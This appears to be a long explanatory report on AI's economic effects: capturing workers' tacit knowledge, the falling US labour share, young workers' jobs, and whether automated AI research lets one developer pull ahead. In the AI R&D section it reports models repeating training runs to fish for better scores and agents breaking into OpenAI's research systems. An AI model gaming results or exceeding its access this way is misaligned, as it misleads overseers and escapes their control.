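In 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners tested AI models on the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at the bench, using questions about experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialties. By this measure, the model had more tacit knowledge than the experts, although answering questions about experiments is different from carrying them out.

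In a trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out a series of biology procedures in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models from mid-2025, and half had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference well within the range of chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69% compared with 55%, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

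The two results are compatible because a model can recognize the likely fault in an experiment when an expert describes it precisely, but a novice may not notice details that an expert would have mentioned, such as a cloudy liquid. Newer models might do better, especially if they could watch through a camera. Still, the trial suggests that a high score on written questions is not reliable evidence that AI can do the work or teach a beginner to do it.

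Laboratories can also avoid the problem by automating skilled manual work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Machines did most of the handling, while people prepared and loaded the materials. This approach works for experiments that a laboratory can standardize, and laboratories are much easier to standardize than old houses.

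### How developers capture skills that experts can't explain

The simplest way for AI to acquire tacit knowledge is to learn from recordings of skilled people at work, such as support chats, traffic filmed from cars and the movements of a remotely controlled robot arm. A model can learn from these to predict what the person would do next in each situation. Recordings also contain mistakes, so they are most useful when they show how things turned out, as the support chats did.

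Developers also pay experts to judge AI's work. An expert sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The developer then gives each answer a score so that the scores predict the choices, usually with the formula

probability that the expert prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the expert should choose it about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88% of the time. After thousands of such choices, a second model can estimate the score of an answer that no expert has seen, and the developer trains the AI system to produce answers that score well.

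This method directly answers Polanyi's point because it only requires people to recognize good work, which they can do even when they know more than they can tell. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help its models learn to build financial models. But the method captures only what is visible in the answer, so it helps little with decisions such as hiring, whose results take years to appear.

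Some developers instead ask experts to write down what a good answer should contain. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 criteria. This is more precise than having experts choose between answers, but it captures only what the physicians could put into words.

An AI system can develop its own tacit knowledge in a practice environment, as AlphaZero did in chess, without learning it from experts. For example, it might practice balancing a set of accounts in a copy of an accounting program. Refusing to be recorded therefore does little to protect experts in fields where practice takes few resources and success is easy to measure, though it protects them more where mistakes hurt people.

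### Who gains from captured knowledge

In the support study, the assistant learned most from the best agents' chats, and those agents gained least from using it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond therefore ask whether employers should pay workers for such data. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) shows why such an advantage would shrink. If one person is more productive than another only because they know the answers to more questions, a chatbot that gives everyone those answers removes the difference. People as a whole make better decisions, but the expert's knowledge loses market value.

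Until now, a skill has belonged to the person who had it. An employer could own a café's ovens but not the manager's sense of what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and lost that knowledge if the manager left. Once an AI model has learned it, the employer can keep a copy. *Generalized Disruption* argues that AI unsettles property rights over "contestable inputs". Workers' know-how is a plausible example, since few employment contracts anticipated that a company might copy it.

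Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI favours central ownership when it acquires tacit knowledge. They start from an established economic theory that whoever owns an asset has a stronger reason to invest effort in it, because the owner can take the asset elsewhere if the working relationship breaks down. If only the manager of a chain's café knows the neighbourhood, the ovens are useless to headquarters without that knowledge, so headquarters gains nothing by owning them. The manager should own them, since ownership gives the manager a reason to keep learning what customers want. This reasoning applies Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot to the question of who should own property.

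If AI can move the knowledge to headquarters, the balance depends on how much there is to gain from running the cafés together. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of a manager's effort increases when headquarters directs the cafés together, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get alone.

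Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés, central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model only if coordination makes a manager's effort about twelve times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a gain of about 20% is enough. AI could therefore shift control to the centre even in companies where local knowledge could already be written down, because until now nobody at headquarters had time to read it.

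Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples show that companies will centralize decisions when they can. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had taken decisions away from the shops. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers choose what each one stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017.

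These examples are much weaker as evidence about AI. They predate today's models, and large retailers also grew because they could buy goods more cheaply. Mrs. Fields is an awkward example of capturing tacit knowledge, since the software mostly applied rules that the founders could already state.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he notes that a franchise's local procedures are often in a manual already, while unwritten skills, such as marketing and managing suppliers, are at headquarters. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and negotiate with suppliers without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on a product development task. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could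 flow outwards, but expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a great deal.

In slides for a 2025 workshop, they add that single AI agents often perform better than complicated groups of agents. This is a poor answer to Goldfarb, because it concerns how best to arrange AI systems, not who should own them. A thousand independent café owners could each use a single agent. They answer objections about skills that AI can't learn more briefly, saying that such objections fight "the premise of the workshop". That is fair for a workshop about AI that can do all cognitive work, but it means the model is no help in judging whether AI will become that capable.

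Goldfarb's case depends on cheap access to good models, which competition between developers currently provides. Both sides also leave out the company that controls the model. If a café chain trains a rented model on its managers' decisions, the contract determines whether the developer can also learn from the result and sell the improvement to other chains. If the developer can, neither the managers nor the chain keep the advantage. Open-weight models would help the chain, since it could train a copy on its own computers without sharing anything with the developer.

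Capturing workers' knowledge could also reduce how much new knowledge they produce. A manager has less reason to make discoveries if they immediately become the company's property, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to invest less in their own skills. As tastes and equipment change, a model trained on last year's decisions goes out of date. Employers would then have to pay people to keep learning, unless AI could learn from customers directly.

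### What would settle the question

A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI can acquire tacit knowledge in general, because the index includes no work in which someone has to learn what a client wants by spending time with them. A convincing test would put an AI system, with a robot body where the job needs one, into workplaces whose records its developer had never seen. The system would get the same introduction as human recruits and work alongside them for a year. Judges would look at real-world results, such as whether patients recovered, repairs lasted and clients came back. The jobs would have to include hands-on work and work that depends on long relationships.

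If the AI did as well as the recruits, tacit knowledge would offer people little lasting protection. If it did well only after studying years of recordings from the same workplace, people would lose their advantage in work that stays the same but keep it wherever the work was changing. If it failed even with those recordings, and larger models didn't help, the economists who expect people to keep well-paid tasks would have a much stronger case. Nobody has run such a test. Progress on freelance projects makes the last outcome look unlikely for office work, but all three are still plausible for electricians and nurses.

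Finding out who gains requires different evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest checking whether companies that adopt AI then take decisions away from local managers, and whether industries that use more of it become more concentrated. Tracking the pay of the people whose work the models learned from would be just as useful. If a company's best support agents earn less a few years after it adopts the assistant, while its profits rise, the company will have gained from the skills it copied.

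## Is income already moving away from workers?

If companies copied workers' skills on a large scale, the effect would eventually appear in national statistics. US employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. But their share began falling decades before chatbots were available, and productivity isn't growing as fast as it would if machines were replacing workers everywhere. The best evidence that AI is having an effect is that young people are getting fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to it.

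### What the labour share measures

Gross domestic income is the total that people, companies and governments receive from production in a country, including pay, profits, rent and some taxes. In theory it equals gross domestic product (GDP), which is about $33 trillion in the United States. The official series, available as FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, divides employee compensation by this total. It is annual, so there will be no official figure for 2026 until the year is over.

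The comparison with 1929 is less dramatic than it sounds, because many Americans then were farmers or shopkeepers who worked for themselves, and the series doesn't count their earnings as compensation. The total is also gross, meaning it includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so an economy that relies more on chips can have a lower labour share even if the owners of capital are no richer.

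The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports another measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. By that measure, the labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) give earlier figures.

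| Period | Labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| End of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Second World War to early 2000s | roughly 60% to 65% |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54% to 57% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

Most of the fall in workers' share of American income came before 2010, more than a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year* (Angelo, 2026) traces the decline back nearly 50 years. GDN Online attributes it partly to globalisation and weaker unions. About 10% of American employees now belong to a union, half the 1983 rate. Some of the decline may not be real. The economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the fall up to then came from how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated self-employed people's earnings.

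The drop of about one percentage point since the end of 2025 is harder to explain by these slow changes. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, credits AI with at least part of the recent rise in productivity, which has outpaced pay. But the economist Gregory Daco thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

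### Why the share is falling while pay rises

The labour share depends on three things:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 4.2% and output per hour by 2.4%, so labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.8%. The labour share fell because businesses' prices rose faster than their unit labour costs. After adjusting for consumer prices, hourly pay was still 0.7% higher than a year earlier. The average worker therefore gained a little while owners gained more, which is milder than a fall in the labour share where real pay also falls.

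Corporate profits have grown very quickly. Measured at annual rates, they rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Together, these increases equal about 1.8% of GDP.

AI can raise profits before it replaces any workers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown by about $59 billion in a year. If it kept 75 cents of each extra dollar after direct costs, its gross profit is running about $175 billion a year higher, equal to half a percent of American GDP. Not all of this counts as American income, but it is large enough to affect the national figures. Owners of capital do gain, but the money comes from companies building AI systems, and the gain would shrink if they stopped buying chips.

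### Why mass replacement should raise productivity

If AI took over a tenth of all working hours and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11%. Spread over five years, that would add about two percentage points a year to productivity growth, nearly doubling it from its long-run average of 2.2%. The effect would be about as large if the displaced workers found equally productive jobs, because total output would rise instead of hours falling.

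Productivity isn't growing nearly that fast. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour had risen 2.1% from a year earlier, and in December the bureau raised its estimate to 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Total hours worked have also risen 0.2% over the past year.

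The economy as a whole grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Faster investment was one of the main reasons, and building a data centre adds to GDP long before its computers do work that people were paid to do. Output per hour grew faster still, at a 4.9% annual rate, but a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The January edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also gave 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, and growth over the following year was about half that.

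Data on corporations outside finance fit the prediction of a shift in income to owners much better. Over the year, their output per hour rose by 5.0%, labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.8% and profit per unit rose by 18.7%. These estimates are preliminary, and statisticians calculate the corporations' output from their incomes, including profits, so a boom in profits can itself raise measured productivity. But several more years like this one would be hard to explain without AI.

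Ordinary productivity growth is strong evidence that AI isn't replacing workers on a large scale today, but it doesn't rule out that replacement has slowly begun. Displaced office workers might move into less productive jobs, which would hold down average productivity. We should also expect modest growth if organisations are slow to adopt AI, or if most jobs still resemble the consultant's, with a few hours of work that AI can't do.

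### Young workers in exposed occupations

Averages for the whole economy can hide large effects on a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such effects in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. They updated their results in August 2026 and summarised them in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

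Occupations can be sorted into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

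About half of this gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. The comparison may also count some people twice. A graduate who becomes a care worker after failing to find a programming job lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

Employment of older, more experienced workers in the same exposed occupations has stayed fairly stable or grown, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing those they have, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to assist their own work.

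Young people's employment has weakened in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment has grown in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. This supports the view that people will keep the tasks AI can't learn from text. It also fits the earlier worry that fewer beginners will get the junior jobs in which people acquire tacit knowledge. The customer support assistant helped novices most, but an employer whose novices improve faster may also need fewer of them.

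The main rival explanation for the gap is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have good replies to this. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

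Education is a more serious problem. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors account for it, which suggests that some of the gap reflects weak demand for graduates in general. Some of the differences also began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction as the main results but depend more on the choice of method. The researchers describe their results as patterns and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

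Other researchers have found similar patterns by different methods. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), compared companies that had hired people to introduce generative AI with companies that hadn't, and found that junior employment fell in the first group relative to the second. A general slump in an occupation is less likely to distort this comparison, but companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

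Even if AI caused the whole gap among young workers, it would explain very little of the fall in the labour share. Suppose young people in exposed occupations would otherwise earn 2% of all pay. If they lost 19% of this and nobody else gained, the labour share would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with its fall of more than 13 points since 1960.

### Studies that find little or no effect

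*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and it ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and that this change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

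*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Aghion and colleagues in which companies that adopted AI tended to have higher employment, including in occupations that seemed likely to lose jobs. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because growing companies may be more willing to buy new technology, and they may also be taking customers from rivals that then employ fewer people.

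These studies conflict with the payroll results less than their titles suggest. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also find no widespread displacement, and the Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks on their own. According to Reuters, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far. New claims for unemployment benefit have dropped to their lowest level in decades.

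When employers lay off few people and hire slowly, workers with secure jobs can still ask for a raise, but their threats to leave are less convincing. Phillips writes that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past five years. Much of that period came before capable AI agents. A fall in labour's share of income also doesn't by itself show that workers have lost bargaining power, because profits can rise for other reasons.

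### Does AI capital replace skilled workers?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, expected more jobs, with AI assisting people in all of them. Luduvice and Pinheiro, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tried to settle the question for the whole economy by estimating an elasticity of substitution between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and ordinary equipment.

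Companies' spending can reveal this elasticity. If firms choose their inputs to keep costs down, then

spending on AI ÷ spending on the combination = c × (price of AI ÷ price of the combination)^(1−r)

where r is the elasticity and c is a constant. If r is 2, halving the price of AI doubles the ratio of spending, because firms switch to AI in large numbers. If r is below 1, they buy more AI but spend relatively less on it, since each extra chip is of limited use without more skilled people and equipment.

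No official series for AI capital exists, so Luduvice and Pinheiro built one. They used data from Epoch AI to adjust chip prices for speed, memory and power, and found that the price of a chip of a given quality fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. The stock of AI capital, adjusted in the same way, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They then looked for the elasticities that best matched several facts at once, including the labour share, the division of pay between skilled and unskilled workers, and the returns that different kinds of capital must earn for investors to hold all of them.

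Their estimate of r is about 0.89, so AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment are complements. If that continued to hold, cheaper AI would slightly reduce the share of spending that goes to AI, which would benefit skilled workers. But 0.89 is close to 1, where shares stay constant, and AI has a weight of only about 2.4% in the model's production. The version they estimated lets AI interact directly only with skilled workers and equipment, so it can't test whether AI replaces unskilled workers.

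AI capital also seems to have grown too fast for falling prices alone to explain. If prices fell at their average rate of about 27% a year, an elasticity of 0.89 implies that AI capital would have grown five- or sixfold relative to the combination between 2018 and 2024, but it grew about 42-fold. Most of the growth must have had another cause, such as AI becoming useful for new kinds of work or companies buying chips ahead of demand. An elasticity estimated from that period reflects how firms used AI then, so it can't show how they will use systems that need less help from skilled people.

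### What young mathematicians expect

Workers' expectations can change before their jobs do. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

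DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) also reports that more than three quarters of respondents said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mostly for fear of falling behind. That $2,400 a year is a noticeable part of a graduate student's income, and it goes to a company whose product may make the student's career harder.

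The survey is good evidence that AI is changing what some young mathematicians plan to do, but it doesn't show that any of them have lost jobs or pay. It began as a questionnaire for one department and spread informally, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, quotes the main question, which asked about the probability of continuing in academic mathematics and did not specify a cause. Young American researchers have other reasons to leave. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, reports that fewer of them plan academic careers amid changes in policy on funding and international students. Still, the answers fit the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that people will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

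### What to watch over the next few years

The labour share can show that income is moving away from workers, but not why. Payroll records can link job losses to particular occupations, but only for the workers they cover, and elasticity estimates depend on the technology firms had at the time. A change in several of these measures at once would therefore be much more convincing than a large change in one.

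| Measure | Latest reading | Would favour a shift to owners | Would favour people keeping valuable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, nonfarm business | 52.7% | Keeps falling by about a point a year | Levels off or recovers as AI use spreads |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.4% over a year | 4% or more for several years, with pay far behind | Any rate, if pay keeps up |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | 19% below comparison group | The gap spreads to experienced workers | The gap closes, or young people find equally good work elsewhere |
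| Elasticity between AI and skilled work with equipment | 0.89 | Rises well above 1 in newer data | Stays below 1 |

The employment figures will change first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks them using ADP's payroll data. A fall in experienced workers' employment would be a more important warning than a wider gap among beginners. Amodei's prediction will have failed if American unemployment remains below 10% in May 2030, although AI could still replace workers later.

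Prices and profit margins can help test the view that competition will spread the gains from AI. Barr thinks much depends on whether AI becomes cheap and widely available or a few winning companies keep the profits. If chip makers' and AI developers' margins fell while workers' pay bought much more each year, competition would be spreading the gains even if the labour share stayed low. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages is a more direct measure than any of these for testing the claim that governments will stop depending on their citizens.

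A crash in AI investment would make the figures harder to interpret. Profits usually fall faster than pay at the start of a downturn, so the labour share could rise for a year or two even as AI got better at replacing workers.

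## Can one developer or country pull far ahead of the rest?

How many owners of capital share the gains from AI, and who decides what the best systems do, both depend on how close together the developers stay. National statistics won't show either, though they may eventually show owners gaining at workers' expense. For now, the leading American companies are within months of one another, and fast followers match their older models at a fraction of the cost. The gap could widen if AI took over the research that produces better AI, because the developer with the best model would then also be best at that research.

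### When a lead feeds on itself

Many inventions speed up research a little, including research into better versions of themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of Xerox's first successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some who were designing better copiers. But the help was far too small to set off runaway progress in copiers.

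A research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, keeps accelerating only if each gain speeds up research by more than the next gain gets harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and models that are twice as capable do it twice as fast. Suppose also that every doubling of the total research done so far produces *r* doublings of capability. Then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

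If *r* is above 1, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer, and the loop produces a burst of progress that fades.

To see how this affects a lead, suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the leader's first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Leader's first three doublings | Leader's advantage after 6 months | Leader's advantage after 36 months |
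|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 1.5 times as capable | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 1.4 times | 4.9 times |

In the last row the follower is still only six months behind after three years, but six months of progress has become worth much more. The result is the same if the follower does no research and copies everything the leader did six months earlier. So copying protects rivals only if it speeds up along with the research. It might, since AI can help with copying too.

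MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software that put *r* above 1, and they think there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would accelerate in this way. These estimates cover periods when people did the research and their computers kept improving, so better computers may explain some of the progress. Researchers working at the same time also hinder one another. Under a cautious assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast.

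This loop can't accelerate forever, but it could still improve AI a great deal before it slows. Language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person does to learn, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why human brains should be the limit on efficiency.

A lead in AI depends on chips as well as software. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI systems the world could run at a fixed level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, with a tenfold gain from more efficient models multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from more hardware. A rival that stole the leader's software could still run fewer AI researchers if it had fewer chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, five American companies at the end of 2025 owned about fourteen times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies combined.

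### How much AI research can AI do?

AI agents can work on their own for much longer than they could a few years ago. The nonprofit METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, puts this length at about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 40 minutes for the best model of 2024 and 12 hours for one released in early 2026. At that rate, it doubles every four or five months.

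*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) is the most detailed published account of what such agents do inside an AI company. It says that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff.

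Agent hours are a poor measure of progress because an agent can work for hours and achieve nothing. Success rates are more informative. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's follow-up from November, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder programming needed to run finished models.

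A doubling in seven months is fast, but 46% is still some way from AI research that runs without people. If agents took over 46% of all research hours and people had to do the rest, research could go at most 1.9 times as fast. The actual speedup may be lower, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to find out which attempts failed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and computing power for experiments to be another limit.

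Outsiders' tests of AI on whole research projects show weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement.

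Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, which had probably learned the human method during training, did better but still didn't match it. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

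In a second test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who had already answered those questions in the unpublished papers graded the agents' results as if for a major conference, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

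The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' own automated reviewers also never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, it said it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a top DeepMind executive, as saying that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if the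 effect is very new. Until the index rises faster, the October account is the better evidence because it rests on measurements rather than an interview.

Together, these results suggest that AI now speeds up AI research but doesn't yet sustain it. They are little help in predicting how long that will last. By the time Epoch AI published its results, developers had already replaced the models it tested, and agents' success on OpenAI's mid-length tasks had doubled in less time than a typical research project takes.

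### Is research judgement a tacit skill?

Most of the problems in the two rejected papers came from poor judgement. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents tested reasonable ideas on small, made-up datasets and treated the results as settled. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never seriously changed course afterwards. When reviewers criticized a design, the agents added caveats instead of finding a better one. They also finished with more than half their budget unspent.

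Good researchers avoid these mistakes without following a rule. They can sense when a result is too weak, or when an approach won't work and they should start again. They usually learned this by working for years with someone who already had the skill. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and two years later that is roughly what has happened.

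AI's contributions to research fit the same pattern. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts deep inventions with improvements that polish existing work. Muon, a human invention, cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest by 21%. An AI system made a piece of code used in protein prediction more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set that task said the AI used much the same strategy as the best people but executed it better. If AI is mainly good at polishing existing work, the loop will speed up for a while and then slow down as the easy improvements run out.

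AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence against this, even though proving a famous conjecture takes insight. A computer can often check a proof, whereas a research direction is hard to judge quickly. Sometimes the only way to find out whether it works is a very large training run, and even a rich company can afford few of those.

Developers can teach AI systems judgement from examples. According to OpenAI, more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Each intervention leaves a record of an experienced researcher noticing that something was going wrong. A company whose researchers correct agents all day collects many of these records and doesn't have to publish them.

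Followers would find it hard to copy a leading developer's judgement about which experiments to run. They can train on a released model's answers, but they can't see the corrections that taught an unreleased model this judgement. It would spread mainly through people, as know-how did among Collins's laser builders, and AI researchers change employers often. If AI systems came to hold the judgement instead, a rival could no longer get it by hiring people.

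### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated the average lag for open-weight models at about three months. The open-weight lag was shorter partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models in the earlier years. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and remain some months behind the frontier.

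A lag measured in months understates the difference in capability that a customer or a rival army would notice. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four or five months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. The lag could stay the same for years while its effects grew, as in the last row of the table above.

Published comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which matter most for the feedback loop because a developer can use a new model for its own research long before selling it. If the leader kept each model to itself for six months and the follower released its models immediately, a follower seven months behind on public tests would be thirteen months behind.

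Safety problems can hide a developer's lead by keeping a strong model inside the company, but they can also slow the leader down. OpenAI paused one important kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after agents broke into its research systems in July 2026. When it later restricted work on those models further, its researchers moved much of the freed computing power to other models, so these measures slowed the company less than the pause alone would suggest.

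Restricted access would make copying harder as well as slower, because followers could no longer train on the stronger models' answers. But followers also learn from announcements. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build by releasing a single graph showing that its o1 model did better the longer it reasoned. A company that announced nothing and sold no access to its models would reveal far less, but it would lose the revenue and leave the market to its competitors.

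The US government is trying to keep Chinese developers further behind by restricting their access to advanced chips. Since 2022 it has limited which chips American companies can sell to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the restricted chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to advanced chips abroad entirely.

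Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. If it releases one a year, the average age is six months, so the typical lag grows by three months and the longest by six. The rule would add more to the lag if Moonshot's models also got weaker for lack of chips, and less if Moonshot found chips elsewhere or learned to manage with fewer. DeepSeek already had to economize when it built its cheap V3 model.

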